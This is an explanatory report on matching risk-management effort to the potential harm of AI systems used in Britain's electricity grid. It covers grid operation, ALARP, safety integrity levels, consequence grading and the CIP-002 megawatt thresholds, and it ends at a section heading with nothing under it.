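# Proportionate risk management for AI in critical infrastructure, with the electricity grid as the main case

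## How a power grid is run and where AI enters

Critical infrastructure means systems such as electricity, water and transport whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy. Organisations that run these systems now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work ranging from searching manuals, where a poor answer may waste ten minutes of an engineer's day, to operating equipment, where a bad command can black out a city. Proportionate risk management means matching the effort put into assessing, approving and overseeing each AI system to the likelihood and severity of the harm it could cause. Judging the likelihood and severity of harm on an electricity grid requires some knowledge of how people run the grid, how fast they have to make decisions, and which decisions AI already affects.

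### Supply, demand and frequency

A grid's transmission network carries power at high voltage over long distances, and its distribution networks carry it the rest of the way to homes and businesses. A system operator keeps supply and demand in balance and the network within safe limits, minute by minute. In Great Britain this is the National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body created under the Energy Act 2023 (Ahmadi, *Volta programme*). NESO does not own the transmission lines. Local network companies, such as UK Power Networks in and around London, own and run the distribution wires. They connect customers, repair faults and stop local cables and transformers from overloading.

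The wires store almost no energy, so the power going in has to match the power coming out at every moment. Frequency shows whether they match. British generators turn in step to produce a current that alternates at 50 cycles per second (50 Hz). When demand exceeds supply, the spinning machines make up the shortfall from their momentum, so they slow down and frequency drops. A surplus pushes it up. Small deviations are normal. NESO tracks how often frequency strays more than 0.3 Hz from target for over a minute, and one of its performance reports shows no such case. If frequency falls much further, to 48.8 Hz, automatic relays begin disconnecting blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

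NESO corrects imbalances mainly through the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which the operators of power stations, wind farms, batteries and other resources set a price for raising or lowering their output. Control-room engineers pick the cheapest options that the network can accommodate, and the network's limits strongly affect which options they can use.

### The N-1 rule

Any line can fail without warning. The N-1 rule therefore requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single major component. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts (MW), link a windy region to a city. With 2,400 MW flowing, each line carries 800 MW and every gauge looks healthy. Lose one line, though, and the other two must carry 1,200 MW each; they trip or overheat, and the failure spreads. The N-1 limit is 2,000 MW, so the operator has to pay the wind farms to turn down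 by 400 MW before anything has gone wrong. (Real networks are messier: power doesn't divide evenly, and operators tolerate a brief overload if a fast remedy stands ready.)

NESO's *Skip rates* describes a stricter version for the boundaries between regions, where engineers assume a fault that takes out a double circuit, meaning two circuits that usually hang from the same towers. If two of the three lines in the example shared towers, the safe flow would be only 1,000 MW.

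This caution is expensive. Britain curtailed about 8.3 terawatt-hours of wind power in 2024, in large part because of network limits. The Tony Blair Institute's *AI for Climate* puts the cost to consumers at £390–400 million. Any tool that lets engineers run the grid closer to its limits without crossing them is worth a lot of money, which explains much of the interest in AI. But an error would also do the most damage when the grid is running close to those limits. Engineers devised the rule for lines, transformers and power stations, and it leaves open whether software that steers ten thousand batteries counts as one component or ten thousand.

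### From milliseconds to weeks

Protection relays act fastest. A relay measures current and voltage on a piece of equipment, and when it detects a fault it opens a circuit breaker, typically within about a tenth of a second. The next fastest is automatic balancing, in which batteries and generators sense a change in frequency and adjust their output, the quickest of them in about a second. Nobody can review either action before it happens, so people exercise their judgement earlier, when they choose the settings and test the device.

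Dispatch and switching take minutes. Dispatch means instructing particular units to change their output, and switching means opening or closing lines to change the path that power takes. An engineer makes each decision, but has others waiting. Scheduling means choosing which power stations should be ready to run, and it happens between a day and a few hours ahead. Outage planning takes days or weeks. Planners work out which lines can come out of service for maintenance while the rest of the grid still meets the N-1 rule, and a colleague has time to redo the whole calculation if something looks wrong. AI output of the same quality is therefore much riskier when there is less time to decide, because people are less likely to catch a mistake.

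### Operational technology and office IT

Operational technology is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. On the grid, it includes relays, the sensors that report line flows, and the control-room systems that open breakers. Office IT handles email, documents and payroll. An IT department can usually install an update overnight or restart a faulty server. A controller in a substation may stay in service for decades, has to respond within a fixed time, and often can't go offline without a planned outage. Confidentiality is a high priority in office IT, but availability and safety come first in operational technology. Grid companies therefore keep the two separate and restrict what passes between them.

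Where an AI tool runs matters a good deal. One that runs on the office side, using a copy of control-room data, can mislead a person but cannot open a breaker itself. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) presents this arrangement as a way to use AI despite old and awkward control systems, with AI offering "enhanced decision support without direct integration into operational control layers". However, the separation protects less than it seems to, because a forecast made on an office server still determines how many megawatts of spare capacity are kept ready that evening.

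### Four example systems

Four systems cover most of the range, from text on a screen to direct control of equipment.

| System | What it reads | What it outputs | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure assistant | Manuals, operating procedures, safety rules | A written answer to a question | The engineer or field worker who asked |
| Demand forecaster | Weather, past demand, solar and wind data | A demand forecast that sets how much reserve to buy | The staff who buy reserve |
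| Switching adviser | Line flows, equipment status, planned outages | A recommendation to open or close certain lines | A control-room engineer, who accepts or rejects it |
| Battery controller | Prices, grid frequency, charge levels, household use | Commands to charge or discharge | Thousands of home batteries, with no person in between |

The first three are advisory systems: a person must act on the output before anything physical happens. (How to divide authority more finely than that is a subject of its own.)

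The procedure assistant is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that answers questions using a company's own documents. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar use, in which language models screen the paperwork when new power plants apply to connect. The assistant is mostly harmless, but a wrong answer about which switch to lock open before work starts on a line could kill someone.

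The demand forecaster informs decisions about reserve, the spare capacity that a system operator pays to keep ready in case its forecasts are wrong. Holding too much reserve wastes money, while holding too little leaves the grid exposed to forecast errors. According to the Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator*, NESO's established method for setting reserve changed only when the clocks changed, to reflect summer and winter, and took no account of the day's weather. The institute worked with NESO on a replacement that would recommend a level of reserve for each half-hour.

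Solar power complicates the forecast because output from a rooftop panel shows up as a drop in demand. Local companies often can't see this output either, so UK Power Networks uses AI to estimate how much its customers are generating. NESO's best-known solar forecasting tool is Quartz Solar, from the non-profit Open Climate Fix. It applies machine learning to satellite images and weather data to predict solar output up to 36 hours ahead. It updates the forecast every minute, while conventional weather models update every few hours and miss fast-moving cloud. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* confirms that the control room uses these forecasts to decide how much reserve to hold. It puts the saving at about £30 million a year, possibly £150 million by 2035.

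Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), summarising an independent review for the UK government, reports that AI halved solar forecasting errors and saves £30 million a year in reserve costs. *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025), from the developer Open Climate Fix, reports that the tool halved *large* errors and is 2.8 times more accurate than its predecessors. The halving and the 2.8 figure can't describe the same measure, since making the average error 2.8 times smaller would cut it by nearly two-thirds. The improvement looks real and worth having, but the exact figures deserve some caution because they come from the developer and its customer.

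The switching adviser has less of a track record. Opening a line forces power onto other paths, which sometimes relieves an overloaded line without the operator having to pay a generator to change its output. There are so many possible switching combinations that a computer might find options an engineer would miss. NESO lists "Network Topology Optimisation" among its planned investments.

A related scheduling project is further along. It is part of Volta, NESO's programme to bring AI and new optimisation software into the control room. NESO's engineers currently schedule generating units through a largely manual, 47-step process. According to NESO's *Volta* page, the £1 million project set out in May 2025 to find out whether an AI adviser could recommend and test schedules from a day ahead to four hours ahead. Another Volta project, the Grand Optimiser, is a partnership with Tapestry, a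 team at Alphabet's innovation lab X. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes it as a design for making many separate models of energy, reserve and other services work together, rather than one giant optimiser.

None of this means that AI runs the British grid. The roadmap that Ahmadi presented, updated in the third quarter of 2025, extends to the end of 2027. It includes one period of running the scheduling adviser in shadow mode and another for the complete linked system. In shadow mode, a system runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. Woodhouse (2026) still described Volta in April as an effort to develop and implement a new dispatch system.

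The battery controller is the one that acts on its own. Its real counterparts are virtual power plants, which are software-run groups of home batteries, electric cars, thermostats and solar panels that trade and respond as a single power station. CSIS cites a US Department of Energy projection that they could meet 10–20% of peak American demand by 2030. In Britain, NESO's *Electricity Markets Roadmap* puts the flexible demand required for the government's 2030 clean power goal at 10–12 gigawatts. Control room staff could not phone that many households, so the coordination has to be automated. A single household's battery is too small to matter to the grid, so the risk lies almost entirely in what the batteries do together.

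### Why operators want help, and how far they have gone

The strain shows in the number of instructions that NESO sends to balance the system. The UK government reports a tenfold increase between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000, but doesn't say what period the count covers. It is almost certainly a month. Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, writes in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* that the control room took over 200,000 actions in June 2026, and mentions thousands of decisions every day. A monthly total of 200,000 fits that description, since it is about 6,700 a day, or one every 13 seconds, whereas a yearly total would be fewer than 600 a day. It is a little odd that the figures for June 2025 and June 2026 are nearly identical, so either the count levelled off or one of the dates is wrong.

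The tenfold rise also happened sooner than the government's dates suggest. NESO was already reporting it in late 2024 and gave two causes. More than 500 new units had joined the Balancing Mechanism since April 2021, a 55% increase, and in December 2023 NESO had launched the Open Balancing Platform, software that can send hundreds of instructions to batteries and small generators with one command. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, according to NESO, average daily instructions to batteries grew by 1,347%, while the volume dispatched grew by 425%. Software turns one decision by an engineer into instructions for many small machines, so engineers are not making ten times as many decisions. This was already the case before Volta delivered anything.

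Forecasting is also getting harder. Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026), a blog's analysis of NESO data, finds that the average day-ahead error used to be about 600 MW but had reached 800 MW by the first half of 2026, with a worst case of 27% of demand on 13 June. The blog suggests rooftop solar, batteries and electric cars as likely causes. Errors rose even though Quartz Solar was by then in daily use. They might have been larger without it, but a better solar forecast hasn't solved the whole problem. Balancing costs are also growing. NESO spent around £2.7 billion on balancing in 2024–25, and Climate Action's *AI emerges as key tool for managing Britain's clean power transition* relays a warning that this could reach £8 billion a year by 2030 if the network's bottlenecks remain.

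AI is used in many parts of the energy system, but only to a limited extent. In *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, Yu (2026) drew on about 80 survey responses and more than 40 interviews for the UK government and judged AI's application across the energy system "partial rather than systemic". Yu considers letting AI carry out grid operations by itself within set limits neither mature nor common anywhere in the world. In an International Energy Agency survey reported by CSIS, 70% of the grid operators who responded used AI to manage and plan their assets and 54% used it to develop the grid, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. They were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advises.

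American utilities are in much the same position. Wilden (2026) reported in October, in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that they use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to repair first. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is a nuisance when the system ranks repairs, but if it advised on switching or controlled a battery, it would leave engineers unable to explain a blackout.

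## What it means for risk management to be proportionate

Risk management is proportionate when the effort put into it matches the risk. Few engineers would insist that an AI system that ranks repairs have records as good as those for one that controls batteries. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, says in its guidance *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) that companies should take measures "proportionate to the likelihood, potential impact and materiality of harm".

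Effort includes paperwork, the hours engineers spend on analysis and testing, the seniority of the approver, the monitoring afterwards, and the restrictions on what the system may do.

The rule requires operators to give riskier systems more scrutiny, and to keep adding safeguards to each system until the next one would cost far too much for the risk it removes. An operator can meet one requirement without meeting the other. For example, an operator that spends ten hours checking its procedure assistant and twenty checking its battery controller is right to give the controller more scrutiny, but twenty hours is still far too few.

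### What proportionality is not

A plain cost-benefit analysis recommends a safeguard only if the harm it prevents is worth more than the safeguard costs. British safety law is stricter and lets a company refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also states that a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk or evidently poor engineering.

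Precaution concerns what to do before anyone knows how large a risk is. In its strong form, it keeps a technology out of use until the developer has shown it to be safe. Proportionality allows use under uncertainty but requires extra effort in return. For nuclear sites, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities* requires the effort spent on assessment to match the possible radiation risks "and their uncertainties". The two ideas overlap, but a proportionate approach can allow cautious use of a technology that strict precaution would keep out of use.

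HSE does not allow small firms weaker safety measures on grounds of proportionality, and its inspectors cannot take a company's size or finances into account. Ofgem accepts "less formal arrangements" for governance in small organisations, which is compatible with HSE's position if it applies only to how a firm reaches decisions. For example, a ten-person firm can settle in one meeting what a large company sends through three committees, but if its software controls 50,000 home batteries, that software needs the same testing as a large company's would.

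Applying identical rules to every system would either create too much paperwork for the procedure assistant or leave the battery controller almost unexamined, depending on how strict the rules were. Some requirements can still apply to every system. For example, a company could require each one to have a named owner and a written record of its purpose, which might be one page long for the assistant and three hundred for the controller.

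### From likelihood and consequence to a level of effort

Engineers usually define risk through three questions: what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences? Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, turns the answers into a formula:

risk = frequency × consequence

Suppose a demand forecaster wastes £20,000 of reserve once a week, and a flaw in a battery controller causes a £1 billion blackout once in a thousand years. Each costs about £1 million a year on average, but hardly anyone would treat the two as equal. HSE observes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each, and believes safety decisions should reflect this. Lundteigen describes the consequence as a range of possible outcomes, so that averaging doesn't hide the worst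 of them.

A risk matrix is the usual way to get from these two quantities to a level of effort. Its rows are bands of likelihood, its columns are bands of severity, and each cell holds an instruction. Here is a simple one, with invented thresholds:

| Likelihood | Minor: under £1m | Major: £1m to £100m | Severe: over £100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than once a year | Standard review | Full review | Full review |
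| Once in ten years to once a year | Light review | Full review | Full review |
| Less than once in ten years | Light review | Standard review | Full review |

Ofgem suggests that companies may find risk matrices useful, and they are quick to fill in, but they can badly misrank risks. For example, a matrix could assign a standard review to a fault that would cost £90 million and happens 0.09 times a year, for an average loss of £8.1 million a year. The same matrix could assign a full review to a fault that would cost £2 million and happens 0.12 times a year. The second fault's average loss is £240,000 a year, about 34 times smaller, but its frequency falls just above the line between two categories.

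Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that such reversals are a general problem. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than a random ranking. This is the normal pattern on a grid, where small forecast errors happen daily and wide blackouts almost never do. A matrix can still separate the procedure assistant from the battery controller, but it is unreliable for close cases.

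### As low as reasonably practicable

The British test dates from 1949, when the Court of Appeal decided whether a mine owner should have made the roof and sides of an underground road secure. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could refuse the work only if that burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Risk specialists call the resulting standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE interprets it as a bias towards safety that should grow with the risk, but has never published a formula for how large the bias should be.

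The test applies to risks in the middle of the scale. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which deals with major accident hazards, calls this the tolerable region, where people accept a risk in return for some benefit as long as the company keeps reducing it. Risks above this region are unacceptable, and risks below it are small enough to be broadly acceptable.

HSE's checklist includes a worked example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put its likelihood at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE multiplies each casualty figure by a cash value (£1,336,800 for a death, in 2003 prices), by the annual likelihood and by 25:

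- deaths: £6,684
- permanent injuries: £2,072
- serious injuries: £512
- slight injuries: £15

Eliminating the risk is therefore worth £9,283. A plain cost-benefit analysis would justify spending no more than that. HSE multiplies this value by a disproportion factor, which might be as high as 10 for an accident this serious, and concludes that it could be reasonable to spend up to about £93,000.

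That is a small sum to prevent an accident that could kill twenty people, and it depends on the estimated likelihood of 1 in 100,000. If the true likelihood were 1 in 1,000, the limit would be £9.3 million. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that uncertainty is generally greatest for rare, severe events. For AI, the inputs would be uncertain by more than a factor of three.

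Most ALARP decisions involve no such calculation, because the company can follow established good practice for the hazard. HSE expects an explicit evaluation where there is no relevant good practice. AI in control rooms is new enough that there often isn't any, so operators have to do the calculation where their figures are least reliable. The Health and Safety at Work Act is about people's health, safety and welfare, so the test covers the risk to a line worker whom the procedure assistant misleads, but not the money a factory loses in a blackout.

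### The graded approach in nuclear safety

Managers use ALARP to decide how far to reduce the risk from one hazard. A nuclear site has thousands of components and activities, so its managers also need a way to divide their attention among them. The IAEA's *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Management System* (2014) describes how they identify each item, work out how much it matters to safety, estimate the probability and consequences of its failure, and choose controls to match. To keep this manageable, most organisations sort items into three or four grades, with the strictest controls for grade 1.

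The grade then determines how deeply staff analyse and test the item, who has to approve it, how detailed the records are, what training people need and how closely the company vets its suppliers. Grading changes how stringently staff apply a requirement but does not remove it, so a grade 4 pump still gets an inspection, but a simpler one.

Two features of the nuclear version suit AI well. The IAEA considers a technology's complexity and maturity when assigning a grade, so a novel device can rank above a familiar one that would do the same damage. The US Department of Energy's definition, *Graded Approach*, adds the stage of an item's life cycle. Software that advises grid operators on switching would then warrant more attention in its first month than after five uneventful years, though an update could make closer attention necessary again.

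### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, puts numbers on the grades. It applies to safety functions: a sensor, some logic and a device that together detect a dangerous condition and act on it, for example by opening a valve when pressure climbs too high. Each function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The levels carry these targets:

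| Level | Chance of failure each time, if needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose the safety integrity level (SIL) by comparing the existing risk with the risk they can tolerate. In an example from the standard's publisher, the IEC (2022), a machine without protection would kill someone about once in ten years. A safety function that fails once in every 80 demands would reduce that to about once in 800 years, and this failure rate falls in the SIL 1 band.

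The work must also be more rigorous at higher levels. According to Lundteigen, project management and documentation are mandatory throughout, but the required effectiveness is low at SIL 1 and 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. From SIL 3 up, the standard highly recommends automated checks on error-prone parts of the programming language, and a team that skips them must explain why. Other duties, such as training staff and recording failures, are the same at every level.

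The numbers alone would not be enough, because they work best for hardware. Relays and valves wear out at random, and engineers can measure how often. Software fails systematically, meaning that a design mistake produces the same failure whenever the triggering conditions recur. The IEC cites an HSE study of 34 control-system incidents in which 44% had their primary cause in the specification, before anything was built. Engineers can't measure a failure rate for such mistakes, so they rely on a stricter process to prevent them. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) explains that civil aviation guidelines go further, deliberately avoiding failure probabilities for software and setting the rigour of development by the severity of the possible effects.

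AI does not fit into this scheme yet. Lundteigen states that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit it, because training data takes the place of an explicit specification, reviewers cannot check the code line by line, and behaviour may be unpredictable. Railways have drawn the same conclusion. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they do not use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track. The restriction also affects advisory systems. The IEC lists decision-support tools "where erroneous results affect safety" among the systems the standard covers, which could describe the switching adviser and even the procedure assistant. An operator that wants to use either therefore needs something else to provide the safety.

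### The argument and its weakest premise

The case for proportionality is short:

1. An operator has a limited number of skilled people and hours for checking AI systems.
2. Those systems differ greatly in the harm they could do.
3. The operator can tell in advance which ones could do more.
4. So it should spend more of its effort on those.

Effort is scarce. An operator can hire more reviewers, but not without limit, and an engineer who spends a week on the procedure assistant isn't spending it on the battery controller. The two systems also clearly differ in how much harm they could cause.

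It is much harder to defend the claim that operators can tell in advance how large a risk is. Ofgem concedes that determining the overall uncertainty of an AI component "may be difficult, and potentially impossible". A sceptic can therefore argue that risk is frequency multiplied by consequence, and that nobody knows how often an AI system will fail. On this view, operators cannot know the risk, so they cannot match their effort to it.

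*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives good technical reasons for the sceptic's view. Engineers decide what conventional software does, so a careful development process is some evidence of a good product. With a machine-learning model, they design how it learns but don't determine what it will learn. Many of the usual ways to build confidence in software, such as mathematical proof that code meets its specification, don't transfer to these models or are still under development. Khlaaf considers estimating the models' failure probabilities an open problem.

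An operator can rank AI systems by risk without knowing each system's exact risk, as long as it can tell that one is clearly larger than another. It can also measure some failure rates directly. The demand forecaster makes 17,520 half-hourly forecasts a year, and staff can compare each one with actual demand, so they soon learn how often it is wrong by 500 MW. But they don't know how it will behave in weather it has never encountered. The switching adviser's failure rate is harder to estimate because its most important advice concerns combinations of faults that may never have occurred before. Pilots usually can't run for long enough to show how often such rare failures happen. Operators can therefore estimate the risk of common errors, but sceptics are right that they can't do the same for rare, severe ones, which are the main reason to manage risk at all.

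Khlaaf's point also reveals an assumption the list omits, that extra effort on a risky system makes it safer. For a large neural network, a tenth month of testing may make it little safer. The proportionate choice would then be to put that effort into restricting what the system can do, or not to use it for that job.

### Grading by consequence and safeguards

The main reply to the sceptic is to stop relying on the failure rate. Companies can instead assume the AI will fail at some point, identify the worst credible result, and consider what would stop it. Aviation already takes the first two steps for software. For the third, Ofgem advises companies to treat the AI as one component of a larger system, and expects the equipment and people around it to provide much of the overall reliability.

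A good safeguard can limit how often an AI causes dangerous episodes, even if the AI's own failure rate is unknown. Suppose that a conventional limiter, with no AI in it, blocks any command that would change the batteries' combined output too quickly. A bad command can then do damage only while the limiter is broken, so dangerous episodes cannot begin more often than the limiter breaks. If the limiter meets SIL 2, it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, or about once in 114 years. This limit holds whether the AI makes a mistake once a month or once a minute, because it depends only on the limiter's failure rate, which engineers know how to estimate.

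The calculation works only if the limiter catches every kind of dangerous command and doesn't fail for the same reason as the AI, such as a faulty update that disables both. Still, pairing AI with a limiter is probably the most promising way to use it near physical equipment. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for a planned international guide to AI and functional safety includes conventional safety functions around an AI system in its scope. A companion document of examples was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC (2026).

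A human reviewer is a much less certain safeguard than a limiter, because nobody can predict how often a reviewer will miss errors after six months of routine approvals. Khlaaf suggests also limiting the conditions in which the system may operate and assessing it only for those, an approach borrowed from self-driving cars. An operator might allow the switching adviser to make recommendations for planned outages in calm weather and turn it off during storms. This rules out some of the worst outcomes without anyone having to estimate how likely they are.

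Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, applied this kind of grading to the electricity industry at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They sorted common uses of AI into four levels of consequence and gave a reason for each. The closest matches to the four example systems are as follows:

| System | Worst credible harm | What stands in the way | Closest rating |
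|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure assistant | A worker touches a live line | Site checks, a supervisor's approval | Low |
| Demand forecaster | Too little reserve when a power station fails | Hours in which staff can correct the forecast | Moderate |
| Switching adviser | Overloaded lines trip one after another | An engineer's decision, made in minutes | High |
| Battery controller | Thousands of batteries destabilise the local network | Limits built into the equipment, if there are any | Moderate or High |

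The ranking is sensible, but it gives the battery controller two ratings. Jones and colleagues rate AI that controls customers' smart devices at peak times as Moderate, because people oversee it and each customer feels only a small effect. They rate software that dispatches thousands of solar panels, batteries and car chargers as High, because its errors could spread across several local lines. The battery controller fits both descriptions, so its rating depends on which one the assessor reads first.

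Their scoring method can also rate a potentially deadly system as low risk, because it adds the categories together. Assessors give a system up to 5 points in each of nine categories, including safety and loss of service, and a total of 15 or less counts as low risk. A procedure assistant that could kill a worker but do no other harm would score 5. Even if every other category carried a minimum of one point, it would score 13. An operator would do better to grade a system by its highest score in any one category.

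Operators can just as easily make the opposite error and grade systems too high, because they can imagine a way for almost any system on a grid to contribute to a catastrophe. The procedure assistant could give the wrong instruction, leading an engineer to open the wrong breaker, which overloads the remaining lines and blacks out a region. Or the forecaster could underestimate demand, so that staff buy too little reserve. If a power station then fails that same evening, frequency could fall so far that relays start to disconnect customers. Both scenarios are possible, but if that is enough to put a system in the top grade, every system goes there and the operator again applies identical rules to all of them.

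The word "credible" is meant to prevent this, but calling a story credible means judging how likely it is, which the method was meant to avoid. HSE has the same difficulty with its wording. It expects companies to consider only "reasonably foreseeable" causes of harm, but notes that whether an unlikely event such as an earthquake qualifies depends on how bad the consequences would be.

An operator can roughly compare the risks of AI systems by counting how many separate things have to go wrong between the AI's output and the harm. A battery controller with no limiter can cause harm with one bad command. A solar forecaster can cause a blackout only if it makes a bad forecast, staff miss the error and a power station is lost, all on the same evening. This count doesn't require a failure rate for the AI, and it gives the operator a reason for treating the two systems differently that outsiders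 can check. But it is reliable only if the failures are independent, and on a grid they often aren't. A storm that throws off the solar forecast may also bring down a line and leave the control room too busy to notice the error. In that case, counting three separate failures would overstate how well the grid is protected.

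## Measuring the size and reach of a deployment

Failures that look separate can share a cause, so an operator cannot judge an AI system by studying one copy at one site. Ofgem cites an independent review that calls for "effective oversight as deployment scales". To follow that advice, an operator has to measure how large a deployment is and how far one error could spread.

Headcount and budget are poor guides to a deployment's reach, though they are the easiest figures to find. A dozen control-room engineers can control a whole country's power supply, while 3,000 field workers using a procedure assistant may each work on only one circuit at a time. Software also costs very little to copy. A firm that has built a controller for 500 home batteries can run 50,000 with much the same staff, which increases the potential damage a hundredfold. NESO's scheduling adviser is only a £1 million project,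 but it could influence which power stations run across Great Britain.

### Seven features that matter more

The megawatts affected are the most power that a single error could add, remove or misdirect at once. Suppose a controller runs 50,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each, or 250 MW in total. If it wrongly switches them all from charging to discharging, the grid has to absorb a change of 500 MW, which is the figure to use. The customers affected are the people and businesses that would lose supply. An operator needs both figures, because 20 MW might supply one steelworks or some ten thousand homes.

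The number of sites is the number of separate places where the system runs or where people use it. More sites make repairs harder, since a technician can restart a control-room server in minutes but can't quickly visit 50,000 homes. More sites also mean more unusual wiring and settings that nobody tested.

Authority to act describes whether a person must act on the output for it to take effect, can veto it, or has no part in the decision. Speed of effect is the time between a wrong output and the harm, which an operator should compare with the time staff need to notice and step in. Reversibility is how fully and how quickly staff can undo the result. They can reconnect a line in minutes and usually restore power to a blacked-out town within hours, but they cannot undo a fatal electrocution.

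A fallback is the method, equipment or staff that takes over when the AI system fails or someone switches it off. A good one starts quickly, can do the whole job for as long as necessary, and doesn't rely on whatever broke the AI. Staff also need to practise using it, because engineers who haven't scheduled power stations by hand for two years will be slow at NESO's 47 steps.

Shared dependence means that several sites or systems rely on the same model, supplier, data feed or settings. It determines whether they fail one at a time or all together.

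### Scoring the four example systems

The scores below run from 1 (little concern) to 3 (serious concern). They are based on four assumed deployments: a procedure assistant used at several hundred substations, a national demand forecaster, a switching adviser in one transmission control room, and a controller for 50,000 home batteries that have no limits of their own.

| Feature | What earns a 3 | Procedure assistant | Demand forecaster | Switching adviser | Battery controller |
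|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megawatts and customers | Over 1,000 MW | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Number of sites | More than 100 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Authority to act | Acts alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Speed of effect | Seconds | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | Death or permanent damage | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fallback | None, or untested | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shared dependence | All copies can err at the same moment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

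Some of these scores are judgement calls. The switching adviser gets a 2 for shared dependence because the checks an engineer would use to catch its mistakes rely on the same line-flow data it reads. It gets a 1 for fallback because engineers still choose switching actions without it, and that score would worsen if they stopped.

Adding up the columns gives a misleading ranking. The procedure assistant scores 13, ahead of the switching adviser on 12 and the forecaster on 11, mostly because people use it in so many places. Taking each system's highest score doesn't work either, because every system has a 3 in at least one column. That rule suits a list of harms, where one severe harm justifies a high grade, but being used at many sites is not a harm.

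The features are more useful when applied in sequence. Megawatts, customers and reversibility show how bad an error could be. Authority, speed and fallback show whether anything would stop it in time, and shared dependence shows how many sites to treat as one. By this method, the battery controller needs the most attention. It moves only 500 MW, but nothing would stop a bad command from reaching the grid, and every battery would respond at once. The switching adviser comes next, because an engineer has only minutes to catch an error that could black out a region. The forecaster could leave the country short of a comparable amount of power, but staff have hours to notice. It makes sense to check the procedure assistant's answers very carefully when they tell workers how to make equipment safe, and to spend little effort on the rest.

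The scores also go out of date. At 100,001 homes, the battery controller's possible swing passes 1,000 MW and its score rises from 2 to 3, even if its code hasn't changed.

### The megawatt thresholds in CIP-002

North American grid companies already use a measure based on size and speed. They sort their computer systems into high, medium and low impact under CIP-002, a cyber-security standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability rules. The category determines which security requirements apply. The current version, CIP-002-5.1a, dates from 2016. In March, the US energy regulator, FERC (2026), approved a successor, NERC's *CIP-002-8*, which keeps the main thresholds. The new version takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies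 that enforce the rules.

At a power station, a system has medium impact if it could, within 15 minutes, disrupt generating units that together produce 1,500 MW or more. Only systems that the units share can meet this test. A control centre that balances supply and demand has medium impact if it handles 1,500 MW of generation and high impact at 3,000 MW. A common control system that disconnects customers when frequency or voltage falls, without an operator starting the process, has medium impact at only 300 MW. The standard therefore sets its lowest megawatt threshold for systems that act without an operator starting them, which is a good precedent for AI.

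A transmission control centre is scored on the lines it monitors and controls. Each line of 300 to 499 kilovolts counts for 1,300 points and each line of 200 to 299 kilovolts for 700. A total above 6,000 means medium impact, so a centre with only the larger lines needs five to qualify. Lines of 500 kilovolts and above add no points because other criteria cover them. FERC describes a field test of 22 companies with totals above and below 6,000, which found no case where the effect on the grid would have justified a medium rating. The threshold therefore looks cautious, at least for that group.

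The main advantage of CIP-002 is that a company can apply it using an equipment list, without estimating how often anything will fail. FERC expects the new version to add only two hours of paperwork for most companies.

The standard would still miss a good deal if operators applied it to AI. A noon forecast that leaves the grid 2,000 MW short at six in the evening causes harm hours after the 15-minute window has closed. The power-station criterion counts megawatts at a single plant location, so it doesn't fit batteries in 400,000 homes, even though together they could supply 2,000 MW. The standard covers the bulk electric system, broadly the transmission grid and larger power stations, so a company that controls only household equipment would probably fall outside it.

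### Consequence and autonomy together

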